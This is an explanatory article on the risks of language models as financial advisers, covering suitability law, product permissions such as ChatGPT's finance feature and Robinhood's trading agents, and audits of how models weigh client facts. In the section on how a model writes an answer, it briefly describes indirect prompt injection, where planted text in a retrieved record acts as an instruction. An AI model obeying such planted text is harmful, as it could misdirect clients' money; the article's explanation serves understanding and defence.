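# Risks of deploying language models as automated financial advisers

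## What financial advice requires and how a language model produces it

An AI adviser is a language model, with the data and tools attached to it, that answers a client's questions about money or acts on them. Some AI advisers only explain, others read a client's bank and investment accounts, and some can place trades. They do work that human financial advisers have long done and that simpler automated services, called robo-advisers, began doing around 2010. The law of financial advice assumes that somebody collects facts about the client, reasons from those facts and can account for the result. Most of the risks arise because a language model can write fluent advice whether or not any of that has happened.

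The use of language models in finance has changed quickly. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, by Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, summarises a June 2024 workshop of 38 technology and finance experts. At that time, language models in automated investment advice did little more than ask users for their details. By November 2026, the UK's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), was telling firms that its main concern was agents that start transactions, move money or make investment decisions, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. An agent here is a model that carries out a task over several steps by calling on other software.

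### What an adviser does

A financial adviser gathers facts about a client, works out what would suit her, recommends it, records the reasons and later checks whether the advice still holds. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats investment advisers as fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to put the client's interests first. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides this duty into loyalty and care. Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must remove conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough that the client can give informed consent. The duty of care includes a suitability requirement, under which a recommendation must fit the client's goals, finances, time horizon and willingness to take risk. An adviser and client may agree on a narrow service, but the client cannot waive the fiduciary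 duty, which also applies to automated advisers.

For an ordinary client, the SEC expects the adviser to ask at a minimum about her financial situation, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals. A full financial plan generally also requires her income, debts, marital status, tax status and insurance. The adviser may usually rely on what the client reports. He must then have a reasonable belief that the advice serves her, which includes considering whether she is both able and willing to tolerate the risk, since she may be one without the other. Whether an investment suits her also depends on what else she owns. A derivative that hedges the interest-rate risk in her other holdings may suit a cautious client, while a speculative derivative may not.

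European rules are more detailed about procedure, prescribing how a firm elicits a client's risk tolerance, records it and turns it into a recommendation (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, *Agentic AI*, 2026). Firms then review their advice, because clients retire or divorce and tax law changes. In the UK, the FCA is replacing its annual suitability review with periodic ones, according to COVER's *FCA limited scope advice to launch in 2027* (2026).

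Human advisers often fall short of all this. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites a study of Canadian households in which advisers' own characteristics, such as how they liked to invest, explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' risk tolerance, age or time horizon did. Those portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable lifecycle funds, which shift from stocks to bonds as retirement nears. On $40,000, the difference is $600 a year. This evidence comes from one country, but it sets a modest baseline for AI advisers, since one that gives very different people much the same portfolio would be repeating a fault found in human advisers.

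### Information, guidance and personal recommendation

The FCA's *Advice or information* (2019) uses opinion to distinguish financial advice, in the legal sense, from information. Information consists of facts and figures, such as a share price or the terms of a product, and advice adds a value judgment that bears on the decision to buy or sell. Guidance, in ordinary use, falls between the two because it helps someone think through a choice without telling them which investment to buy.

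A personal recommendation is more tightly defined than information or guidance. The FCA's *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations* defines it as a recommendation that concerns a particular investment, is made to someone as an investor or an investor's agent, and is not made exclusively to the public. It counts only if the firm also presents the investment as suitable for that person or bases the recommendation on her circumstances. "Stock funds can lose a third of their value in a year" is information. "Money you will need soon is usually safer in cash or short-term bonds" is guidance. "Put $32,000 of your savings into this bond fund" is a personal recommendation.

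A chat can move from information to a personal recommendation in two sentences, with nothing on the screen to mark the change. As an example of a personal recommendation, the FCA cites highlighting one product with the words "people like you tend to buy this product". A list of investments with a suggested percentage for each will probably count as well. A disclaimer rarely changes this if the customer could reasonably expect the firm to have considered her situation. If an investor asks for a recommendation, almost any reply is likely to count as advice.

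The UK has recently expanded the options between general guidance and full financial advice. Since April 2026, firms with permission have been able to offer "targeted support", which Mondaq's *Targeted Support And The Advice Gap* describes as recommendations aligned to a group of consumers with a shared need. Nineteen firms had that permission by December, according to LBC's *Customers ‘to get more support to make informed decisions about their money’*. Investment International's *FCA unveils limited scope advice reforms* explains that new rules will also make it easier, from June 2027, to give "limited scope" advice, a personal recommendation based on a narrow set of facts about one client. The recommendation must still be suitable, and because advisers will normally ask fewer questions, choosing the right ones will matter more.

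### One client and a rule-based service

Ruth, an invented client, is 58, has $40,000 in savings and needs the money in three years. She calls herself an "aggressive" investor.

*How to assess the client's knowledge and experience?* (Bailey, 2020) distinguishes risk tolerance, the volatility a client is willing to accept, from capacity for loss, which depends on how far she relies on the investment to meet her goals. Ruth may be sincere in calling herself "aggressive," but the word describes only her tolerance. Her capacity depends largely on when she needs the money, which is in three years. Suppose she puts 90% of her $40,000 in savings into stocks, and stocks fall 40% in the first year, roughly what the US market lost in 2008, while the other 10% holds its value. She would have $25,600 left, and it would have to grow 25% a year for the next two years to be back at $40,000 when she needs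 it. A 35-year-old with the same temperament could wait for stocks to recover.

Regulators expect advisers to notice this. The FCA requires firms to ask, where relevant, how long a client wants to hold an investment. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists two effective practices for digital advice that fit Ruth's case: assessing both risk capacity and risk willingness, and dealing with contradictory answers. More risk might be reasonable if Ruth also had a generous pension or could put the date back, so an adviser has to ask about both.

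A robo-adviser is an older automated service that uses fixed rules to match a client's questionnaire answers to a model portfolio. In the standard pipeline described by Gamba and colleagues, the client answers questions about her finances, goals, time horizon and risk tolerance, and an algorithm puts her in a risk category. The service builds each category's model portfolio from exchange-traded funds (baskets of securities that trade like a share). Software then rebalances the account by selling holdings that have grown past their intended share of the portfolio and buying those that have fallen below it.

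Ruth's stock allocation depends on how the service combines her willingness and capacity to take risk into a final score. A hypothetical service scores each from 1 to 10 and puts 10% of the portfolio in stocks for each point of the final score. Ruth scores 9 for willingness and 2 for capacity.

| Rule for the final score | Score | Share in stocks | Left after a 40% fall in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
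| Willingness only | 9 | 90% | $25,600 |
| Average of the two | 5.5 | 55% | $31,200 |
| Lower of the two | 2 | 20% | $36,800 |

A careful service would use the lower score, or stop and ask about the contradiction. SEC staff guidance from February 2017, reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), suggests adding alerts for inconsistent answers. The staff had found that some services relied on little more than age, income and goals, often with no one available to ask a follow-up question. Many also let clients choose a portfolio other than the one recommended, so Ruth could still overrule the result. The staff suggested that the service then explain why another portfolio might fit her better.

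An advantage of a system with fixed rules is that someone with access can inspect it. The same answers always produce the same portfolio, so a tester can change "three years" to "twenty" and see how the portfolio changes. In practice, outsiders have found the rules hard to see. Gamba and colleagues review audits from about 2018 to 2020 in which some questions had no observable effect on the client's risk category. The audits also found that services that gave a client the same risk label could hold substantially different portfolios for her. Fixed rules can be bad, but an auditor can establish that a question has no effect only because everything else stays the same while he varies the answer.

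### How a language model writes an answer

A language model of the kind now in use has no table from scores to portfolios. It is autoregressive: it writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), choosing each from probabilities that depend on all the text before it. For a text of *T* tokens,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence. The model supplies these conditional probabilities. At each step, a neural network takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

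When Ruth asks a question, the model generates its answer as a continuation of the context, which is all the text it reads before answering: the operator's instructions, the client's words and any retrieved records. A model will very likely have learned in training that money needed soon belongs in safe assets, and it will usually give that advice, but no code requires it to.

Answers therefore vary between runs. Suppose the model has written "I would put most of it in" and gives "bonds" a probability of 0.7 and "stocks" 0.3. If Ruth asks twice, the chance that the two answers disagree is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Every later token depends on this choice, so an answer that starts by recommending stocks will tend to go on to justify them. An operator can remove most of the variation for identical contexts by having the software always take the most probable token. Tiny rounding differences in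 the hardware can still change the choice when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, and a reworded question is a new context, so its answer may differ.

A language model can also recommend a portfolio without a separate calculation. A robo-adviser gets "20% stocks" from a rule, but a language model may generate the figure as a run of probable tokens, in the same way as the sentence around it. Feng and colleagues distinguish generative AI, which handles conversation and explanation, from analytical AI, which optimises portfolios and forecasts risk, and they want the two combined. Many products may well combine them, but the client sees similar prose either way. Current models are good at arithmetic and often write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which helps a great deal. However, the reasoning is still generated text, and whether it covers Ruth's capacity for loss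 can differ from one run to the next.

The formula also has only one list of conditions, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ₋₁, so the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Markers label which part came from the operator and which from the client, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight, but no separate channel for commands enforces this priority. A well-built robo-adviser stores each questionnaire answer as a value in a field, and nothing a person types there can rewrite the scoring rule. A language model has no such barrier, so text that an outsider plants in a retrieved record can work as an instruction (an attack called indirect prompt injection).

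### One request, from question to order

Ruth types, "I'm an aggressive investor. Where should I put my $40,000?" She does not mention the three years, but she did in a chat last spring, and the service saved a note of it.

Before the model writes anything, the surrounding software collects Ruth's balance, recent transactions and perhaps the note about when she needs the money. A full account history is long, so the software usually has to select records, and it may do this by their similarity to her question. Because she is asking where to put the money, the note may not be similar enough for the search to find it. If the search misses the note, even a capable model has no information about the date. The software then combines the operator's instructions, the selected records and Ruth's message into a single context, and the model starts generating a response.

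With the note in the context, a good answer points out the conflict and suggests something safer, or asks whether the date could move. A poor answer focuses on "aggressive", the most vivid word in her message, and proposes a stock fund. Under the FCA's reasoning, the poor answer could still be a personal recommendation. If a firm has collected facts about a customer and she can reasonably expect it to take them into account, its recommendation counts as based on her circumstances, even if the firm didn't use them.

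The model may also make a tool call, which is a request to other software, for example to fetch transactions or place an order. The model writes the call as text in a fixed format that names the tool and its inputs. The surrounding software reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to continue generating text. Many systems now make these connections through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024. Major providers adopted it within a year, according to Gamba and colleagues.

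A firm can restore much of what the robo-adviser had by putting its scoring rule behind a tool call, so that the percentage Ruth receives comes from a calculation an auditor can repeat. This works as long as the model makes the call, passes on "three years" correctly and reports the result unchanged. An order to buy $36,000 of a stock fund is a short piece of structured text, just like a request for a calculation. The software around the model determines whether the order goes straight to the market or waits for Ruth's approval.

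## The products in use and what each is allowed to do

The operator of an AI adviser decides which records the model may read and which tool calls the surrounding software will carry out. Current products fall into four groups by these permissions.

A general chatbot without account data reads what Ruth types and replies. A chatbot that reads accounts can also look up her balances, her debts and what she spent last month, but it still only replies. An assistant inside a bank's app works with accounts held at that bank, which may let it carry out simple requests, such as a transfer. An agent that trades can place orders based on its own conclusions.

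More than 200 million people a month were already using ChatGPT for budgeting, investment questions and financial planning before it could read anyone's accounts, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). With a plain chatbot like this, the user has to supply the facts and place any order through a broker, so a bad answer costs the user nothing until they act on it.

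### ChatGPT's finance feature

OpenAI began letting ChatGPT read users' financial accounts on 15 May 2026, through a feature called Finances. It first offered the feature as a preview to US subscribers on the Pro plan, which cost $100 a month according to the news site Quartz, and added the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. OpenAI's *Napomene o izdanju* (2026), the Croatian version of its release notes, gives 2 October as the date the feature was extended to US users of the Free and Go plans.

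To connect an account, the user signs in to her bank or broker through Plaid, a company that passes financial data from institutions to apps. Plaid connects to more than 12,000 institutions, including Chase, Schwab, Fidelity and Robinhood. ChatGPT then imports her balances, transactions, investments and debts, sorts the transactions into categories and shows them on a dashboard. It does not receive full account numbers.

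Finances in ChatGPT has read-only access to a user's connected accounts. According to OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT*, as it stood in November 2026, the feature cannot move money, pay bills, make trades, change retirement contributions, open or close accounts, or file taxes. If it gives a bad answer, the user's money doesn't move unless the user moves it.

In September, OpenAI added a separate connection to the credit bureau Experian, which supplies the user's credit report and a score between 300 and 850. Users can ask how their credit might affect a rental application or a mortgage (Infobae, *ChatGPT ya permite ver el puntaje crediticio*, 2026). The report updates monthly, so a debt repaid last week may still appear.

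Account data has other gaps. A bank may share a balance but not the transaction history, or a loan but not its interest rate. OpenAI also warns that spending totals can be wrong when the software counts transfers or credit card payments as spending. If Ruth buys $1,500 of goods on a card and then pays the bill from her bank account, counting both gives a total of $3,000. She can ask ChatGPT which transactions it counted and correct it, but only if she notices the error.

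Bank records don't contain Ruth's plans, so ChatGPT keeps "financial memories", which are notes on goals and obligations the user has mentioned, such as a planned car purchase or a loan from parents. Ruth's three-year deadline would belong in these notes, which she can view and delete. If she disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but whatever she discussed in past conversations stays until she deletes those too. Her ordinary ChatGPT settings determine whether OpenAI may train models on the conversations.

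### What the account data adds, and how well ChatGPT uses it

OpenAI's launch announcement includes two sample answers to a user who wants to save a little more over the next few months. Without account data, ChatGPT offers general tips, such as cutting back on takeaways and cancelling subscriptions. With account data, it uses the user's $110,000 salary and her spending between 1 February and 9 May to propose a limit for each category. The second answer is far more specific, but it contains a mistake that a reader can find by dividing the spending by the 98 days it covers.

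| Category | Average spending per month | Proposed limit per month | Saving if she keeps to the limit | Saving ChatGPT counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $500 | $450 | $50 | $200 |
| Shopping | $390 | $300 | $90 | $200 |
| Transport | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries | $670 | $545 | $125 | $125 |

With another $30 from cancelled subscriptions, the limits would save about $345 a month. ChatGPT counted $705 and so advised her to send $500 a month to savings automatically, which would leave her about $155 short each month. Part of the gap may be explained by ChatGPT's remark that shopping can drift up to $500 or more in some months, but it gives no such figure for dining or transport. The answer drew on real account data and looked precise, yet its estimate was about twice what the changes would save, and OpenAI published it as a showcase. One sample from a product launch cannot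 show how often this happens.

OpenAI built a benchmark of difficult personal finance tasks, and more than 50 finance professionals provided the criteria and grading. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model in Finances at launch, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account* reports that the older GPT-5.3 Instant scored 59.4, so the choice of model makes a large difference.

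A score of 79 is a weighted mix of the experts' view of an answer's quality and the answer's accuracy, so it does not mean that 79% of the answers were right. The announcement gives only the combined figure. If the two counted equally, a model could reach 79 with 79 on both, or with 95 for quality and 63 for accuracy. The second model would be the more dangerous adviser, because its answers would read well and often be wrong. The announcement also gives no score for human advisers on the same tasks. The figures are for models from spring 2026, which OpenAI has since followed with the GPT-6 series.

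OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT does not replace professional financial advice and, on its help page, that it is neither a fiduciary nor a registered investment adviser. But the company plans to move "from answers to action" with partners such as Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax. In OpenAI's examples, a user could check her chances of approval for a recommended credit card and apply for it inside ChatGPT, or get an estimate of the tax on a stock sale and book a session with a tax expert. Zach Perret, Plaid's chief executive, also expects the product to change. He told Bloomberg, as quoted by Quartz, that "what we launch with is not what we'll end with".

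The user still decides whether to apply, even when applying takes one tap. But a chatbot that recommends a card and also takes the application is much closer to selling than one that only explains how cards differ.

### Assistants inside a bank's or broker's own app

A bank already holds its customers' account records, so it can show them to an assistant without using Plaid. It also runs the payment system, so it can decide whether the assistant may carry out each request. Bank of America added an assistant called Erica to its app in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Customers could ask it to find a transaction or transfer money between accounts, and it matched their requests to functions the bank had built in advance.

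The same caution is possible in investing. SoFi, an online bank and broker, keeps its AI inside its own app. The comparison site Finder recommends SoFi's Composer to cautious investors because it executes predefined strategies that the customer has already reviewed. The customer approves a rule once, and the software has no discretion when it places the order. This is close to a robo-adviser, except that the customer picks the rule. An assistant inside a bank's app usually has access to less of a customer's finances than ChatGPT does, because the bank only has records of its own accounts unless the customer links others. Ruth's bank might have a record of her $40,000 but not of her pension.

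### Robinhood's trading agents

Robinhood, a US broker, went much further on 27 May 2026, when it let customers connect their own AI agents to its trading system through the Model Context Protocol. The customer adds Robinhood's server to an agent such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, logs in, opens a separate "agentic" account and puts money into it. She can then give the agent instructions in ordinary language. One example in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is a standing order to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day.

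The separate account is the main safeguard in this design. If Ruth puts $2,000 into it and gives that instruction, the agent can make 20 purchases before the money runs out, however long the stock keeps falling. It cannot access the other $38,000. The protection depends on how much she puts in, though, and nothing in this arrangement checks whether she can afford to lose that amount.

The account also does not limit what the agent can read. A connected agent can see the account numbers, positions, balances and order history for all of the customer's Robinhood accounts. The ChatGPT finance feature receives less data and cannot trade. Finder notes that once the data reaches the company that runs the agent, it is outside Robinhood's security environment and subject to that company's terms.

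Whether a customer approves each order depends on what she has told her agent. She can ask to see each order first, but Robinhood warns that an agent told to act without asking can trade without her confirmation. In mid-November, Robinhood was still rolling out its own approval step for outside agents, and not every customer had it. Other protections help after an order has gone through. Customers get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. The Paypers reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with the agent's actions to help settle a dispute.

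Robinhood launched a payment card for agents on the same day. The agent gets a virtual card with a spending limit and never sees the real card number, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Customers can require the agent to get their approval for each purchase.

A product's name therefore does not always show what it is allowed to do. ChatGPT cannot place a trade through Finances, but it can place one if the user has connected it to Robinhood's server.

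Connecting an outside agent takes some technical confidence. On 29 September Robinhood announced Robinhood Agents, which does not require it. A customer names an agent inside the app, opens the dedicated account and picks a model. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described a demonstration that offered two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. He reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but the company's announcement said only that eligible US customers would get the agents "soon". By mid-November they were available in the app.

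The in-app version has stricter default settings. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time, and the agent must get their approval for each trade unless they turn off that requirement, which they can do at any time. Some customers may approve trades without reading what they are approving.

A planned feature called Loops would give some customers a reason to switch approval off. A Loop is a standing instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly, such as checking the market every morning and buying when certain conditions hold. Robinhood (2026) also suggests an overnight strategy that looks for opportunities while the customer sleeps. If the agent has to wait for approval, it cannot make those trades until she wakes up. Loops were still "coming soon" in mid-November.

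Robinhood also sells extra data for agents to use, mostly for $5 to $30 a month per source, including feeds on options trading, politicians' share dealings and social media posts about stocks. These feeds are expensive for a small account. A $10 monthly subscription costs 6% of a $2,000 account each year, more than twice what the Canadian households in Feng and colleagues' review paid for their portfolios. Using the model costs extra, although Robinhood made GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026.

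### How much customers use trading agents

The Information reported that Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July. The total was over 150,000 by late September and about 200,000 by mid-November, which is still only about 0.7% of Robinhood's customers.

The activity figures are easier to misread. Robinhood announced in September that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, which Roberts described as agents "transacting" that often. Robinhood's wording is safer, because looking up a price or a balance also counts as using a tool. The figure works out at nearly 200 uses a day for every agentic account then open, and few customers can have been making that many trades. The Information found in the summer that some customers seemed to use their agents mainly for research, and that most were experimenting rather than replacing their main accounts.

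By mid-November the accounts had generated more than $1.6 billion in trading volume, according to Finder, or about $8,000 per account. Volume is the total value of every trade, so a customer who buys and sells the same $1,000 of stock four times contributes $8,000. The typical sum at risk may well be much smaller than $8,000, and none of these figures measure customers' gains or losses.

Robinhood's competitors eToro, Coinbase and Webull also let customers connect their own agents, and agents on Webull can also trade futures. Agents on Robinhood could trade only stocks at first, but can now also trade options and cryptocurrency, which makes it possible to lose the money in the account much faster.

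Robinhood says that hosting an agent is not giving advice, and it leaves customers responsible for every trade. The table lists the permissions as of late 2026.

| Product | Data it reads | Actions allowed | Whose approval it needs | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot without account data | What the client types or uploads | Replies only | None, since the client carries out any decision herself | An AI company |
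| ChatGPT with Finances | Balances, transactions, investments, debts, financial memories and, if connected, a credit report | Replies only | The client's, to connect each source of data | OpenAI, with data from Plaid and Experian |
| Assistant in a bank's app | Accounts at that bank, and any others the client links | Whatever the bank permits, such as a transfer | Depends on the bank and the request | The bank |
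| Client's own agent connected to Robinhood | All her Robinhood accounts, with account numbers | Trades in stocks, options and cryptocurrency, in the agentic account only | The client's if she has required it, otherwise nobody's | An outside AI company runs the agent, and Robinhood executes the orders |
| Robinhood Agents | Her portfolio, market data and any paid feeds | Research, and trades in the agentic account only | The client's for each trade, unless she switches this off | Robinhood, with models from OpenAI or Anthropic |

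## Whether the advice fits the client

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether the client's circumstances shaped it. An AI adviser might mention a client's age, savings and three-year deadline, and still propose the portfolio it would give anyone who used the word "aggressive". To find out, a tester has to vary the facts across many clients and see which facts change the portfolio.

*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested four OpenAI models and found a fault it calls heuristic collapse, in which the advice depends almost wholly on one or two facts about the client although the model received many. An answer with this fault can be fluent, accurate and reasonable when read alone. The advice also doesn't look generic, because portfolios still differ from client to client.

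### A test with 1,000 invented clients

Ross and Lo generated 1,000 client profiles. Each included an age between 25 and 75, an income, savings, debts, dependants, education, marital status, investment experience, a time horizon and one of four levels of risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive. Many of these characteristics are related in real people. Older clients tend to have more savings, for example, which makes it hard to tell whether a model responded to age or to savings. They therefore used Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the whole range of each characteristic while keeping the characteristics almost unrelated. The correlations between age, income and savings were all below 0.07.

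Ross and Lo prompted each model to act as an experienced financial adviser and gave it a client profile and a menu of 20 products, including savings accounts, Treasury bonds, index funds, gold and cryptocurrency. The model had to choose products, give each a percentage and explain its choices. They tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and the Nano, Mini and full versions of the newer GPT-5.4.

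Ross and Lo then fitted surrogates to the results. These are simple statistical models that predict, from a client's facts, what the language model will recommend. For each type of asset, they tried a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and ridge regression, which uses a weighted sum of the client's facts. They kept whichever predicted better on profiles that weren't used to fit it. Little can be learned from a surrogate that predicts badly, but the one for GPT-4o's stock allocations explained 88% of the variation between clients.

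A surrogate also shows how much each fact contributes to its predictions. Ross and Lo scaled these contributions into shares that add up to 1, then squared the shares and summed them to get the feature concentration:

$$FC=\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j^{2}$$

*s*ⱼ is the share of fact *j*, and *k* is the number of facts. Economists use the same formula to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If risk tolerance has a share of 0.88 and four other facts have 0.03 each, the feature concentration is 0.88² + 4 × 0.03², or 0.778. If all five had equal shares, it would be 5 × 0.2², or 0.2, the lowest value possible with five facts. If one fact had the entire share, it would be 1.

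### How much depended on stated risk tolerance

GPT-4o's stock allocations had a feature concentration of 0.780, almost the same as in the lopsided example. Aggressive clients got stocks, conservative clients got bonds, and income made very little difference. Ross and Lo put the weight of stated risk tolerance at 57% to 88% across most models. Their detailed results for stocks alone range from 53.5% to 88.2%.

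| Model | Weight of risk tolerance in stock allocations | With web search | Similarity of clients' portfolios | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The newer models relied less heavily on a single feature. GPT-5.4's top feature for stocks had a 55.3% share, so its feature concentration there cannot exceed about 0.51. Its allocation to cash and savings depended most on how much money the client could access quickly, which is sensible.

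High concentration is not always a fault. In GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts, 84% of the weight fell on whether the client was saving for education. The menu included a college savings plan, which is of little use to other clients. The careful robo-adviser in Ruth's example, which takes the lower of her scores for willingness and capacity, uses only two facts. If both scores varied equally across clients, each would have half the weight and the feature concentration would be 0.5. GPT-4o's 0.780 for stocks is worrying because time horizon and income were among the facts with little weight, and a client's capacity for loss depends on both.

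Ruth combines the label "aggressive" with the shortest of the test's four time horizons, one to five years. Only about one profile in 16 can have had that combination, and the weights are averages over all 1,000 clients, so they do not show directly what advice she would receive. Suppose a model puts 20%, 40%, 65% or 90% in stocks according to the four levels of risk tolerance, but cuts aggressive clients with the shortest horizon to 20%. This rule would serve Ruth well, and risk tolerance would still account for about 65% of the variation in the model's advice. GPT-5.4's weight of 55% is therefore compatible with careful handling of her case. GPT-4o's 88% is harder to excuse. With the same percentages for all other clients, it would allow a cut only to about 50% in stocks, even if time horizon were the only other fact that counted. That would still put $20,000 of Ruth's money in stocks.

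### What web search changed

Ross and Lo ran every profile a second time with instructions to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions first. They had to make the search compulsory because the model never searched when search was just available, and did so for 0.7% of clients when the prompt encouraged it.

Searching spread each portfolio over more kinds of asset in all four models, although the gain for GPT-5.4 was tiny. In the three GPT-5.4 models, searching also made different clients' portfolios more alike. The similarity score in the table takes the percentage of each product in two portfolios, then divides the sum of the smaller percentages by the sum of the larger ones. If one client has 60% in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund, and another has the reverse, the score is 80 divided by 120, or 0.67. Ross and Lo suggest that searching steers a model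 towards the same current products whoever the client is.

GPT-4o gave clients the least similar portfolios but also had the worst heuristic collapse. Both can be true because a model that uses only the words "aggressive" or "conservative" can still give those two clients completely different portfolios. A firm that checks only whether its clients receive different advice would not detect that the model ignores the rest of what they say.

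The written explanations are also a poor guide to whether the advice fits the client. Two other AI models compared each model's explanations with and without search for 100 clients. GPT-5.4's portfolios became less personal with search, but the two models found that its explanations dealt more explicitly with matters such as the client's debts and tax situation.

### Judging advice without a correct answer

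Nobody knows the correct portfolio for any of these clients. Good advisers disagree, and the best choice depends on contested assumptions about future returns. Ross and Lo accept this but argue that the right method for turning a client's facts into a portfolio, whatever it is, should not be possible to approximate from a single fact. A tester can therefore check which facts change the advice without first deciding what the advice should be.

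Judging whether advice fits a client requires a view of which facts about the client ought to matter. In the simplest versions of portfolio theory, investors' attitude to risk accounts for all the differences in how much they should hold in stocks, so it would be correct to base that decision on risk tolerance alone. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (2025), Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues tested 32 language models on 64 investor profiles and judged them generally capable of suitable advice. According to Ross and Lo, the models in that study also relied on stated risk tolerance, and the two teams differ mainly over whether this is a fault.

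The law supports Ross and Lo on that question, since suitability also depends on a client's ability to bear losses. But their method can only find faults in a model's advice as a whole, not show that any one client received an unsuitable portfolio. The clients were also invented, with combinations of age, income and debt that would be rare in a real customer base.

*One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the SAFE institute in Frankfurt, gave leading models the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, in each country's language. The advice was nearly the same across countries, although the explanations referred to local conditions. The choice of model affected the advice more than the country did. The models also did not account for the household's assets and debts when the prompt stated them.

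### When the same client gives a different answer

Heavy reliance on stated risk tolerance matters more because people often state it inconsistently. The US Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances asked households in 2007 and again in 2009 to choose one of four answers describing how much financial risk they were willing to take. Of the 3,712 households in which the same person replied both times, 41% gave a different answer the second time. Some had surely changed their minds during the financial crisis. But in a Swiss and German study with no crisis between the two interviews, about a third of people changed their answer by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10 within six months.

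Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, measured how this affects AI advice. In October 2026 they gave seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the profiles of 800 of the American households. Each profile contained the person's age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and answer to the risk question. Each model recommended a percentage to hold in stocks, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, with everything else unchanged.

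The recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model, including people who answered the same way twice. For those whose answer changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation in a model's output explains little of the effect. On savings of $40,000, a change of 24 to 35 points moves $9,600 to $14,000 into or out of stocks because the client answered differently.

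Some movement is right, since the answer does carry information. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula from the theory of testing, which treats an answer as a mixture of the person's true attitude and noise:

$$\hat t=m+\lambda(x-m),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\rho-R^2}{1-R^2}$$

Here *x* is the client's answer, *m* is the answer predicted by the other facts about her, and *t̂* is the best estimate of her true attitude. The correlation *ρ* between people's first and second answers was 0.47, and the other facts explained 21% of the variation in answers (*R*²). This makes *λ* 0.33, so the estimate should move only a third of the way from the predicted answer to the stated one. If the other facts about a client predict a 2 on the four-level scale and she answers 4, the best estimate is about 2.7.

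By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have. This estimate is less certain than the measured swing because it depends on how much of the change in people's answers was noise. If the question were much more reliable than the survey suggests, with a correlation of 0.8, the ratio would fall to between 1.1 and 1.5. The researchers also had to assume that a model shows its true response to a client's attitude when the prompt describes her answer as very reliable.

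The swings were largest for clients under 40, averaging 20 points, compared with 10 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also limited how much older clients should hold in stocks. For clients with the highest risk rating, they recommended about 85% to those under 40 and 55% to those over 60, so current models clearly take age into account. However, none of these profiles included a time horizon, so the audit cannot show how the same models would respond to Ruth's deadline.

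### Three ways to steady the advice

Bakshi and colleagues first tried adding a line to the prompt saying that about four in ten people change their answer. This cut the average swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points in six of the seven models, but hardly changed it in GPT-6.1 Sol. However, the models then gave age more weight and moved everyone towards a middling portfolio. For clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%, which is $8,800 of a $40,000 investment.

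The second remedy added three questions about how likely the client would be to make particular investments, such as putting 10% of her income into a growth fund. In most models, the advice varied less for the same client, but it also differed less between clients, so its consistency did not improve relative to those differences. The average share in stocks fell by 6 to 12 percentage points.

The third was to ask the client what she meant. The researchers showed the models the client's earlier answer and a new one that differed by one level. A scripted client then explained either that she had misunderstood the question or that she had changed her mind. A good adviser should keep the earlier answer if she misunderstood and use the new one if she changed her mind.

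| What the adviser does | Movement in stock share after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once |
|---|---|---|
| Advises at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Advises at once, with the warning about unreliable answers | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Asks one clarifying question first | 1.9 points | 112% |

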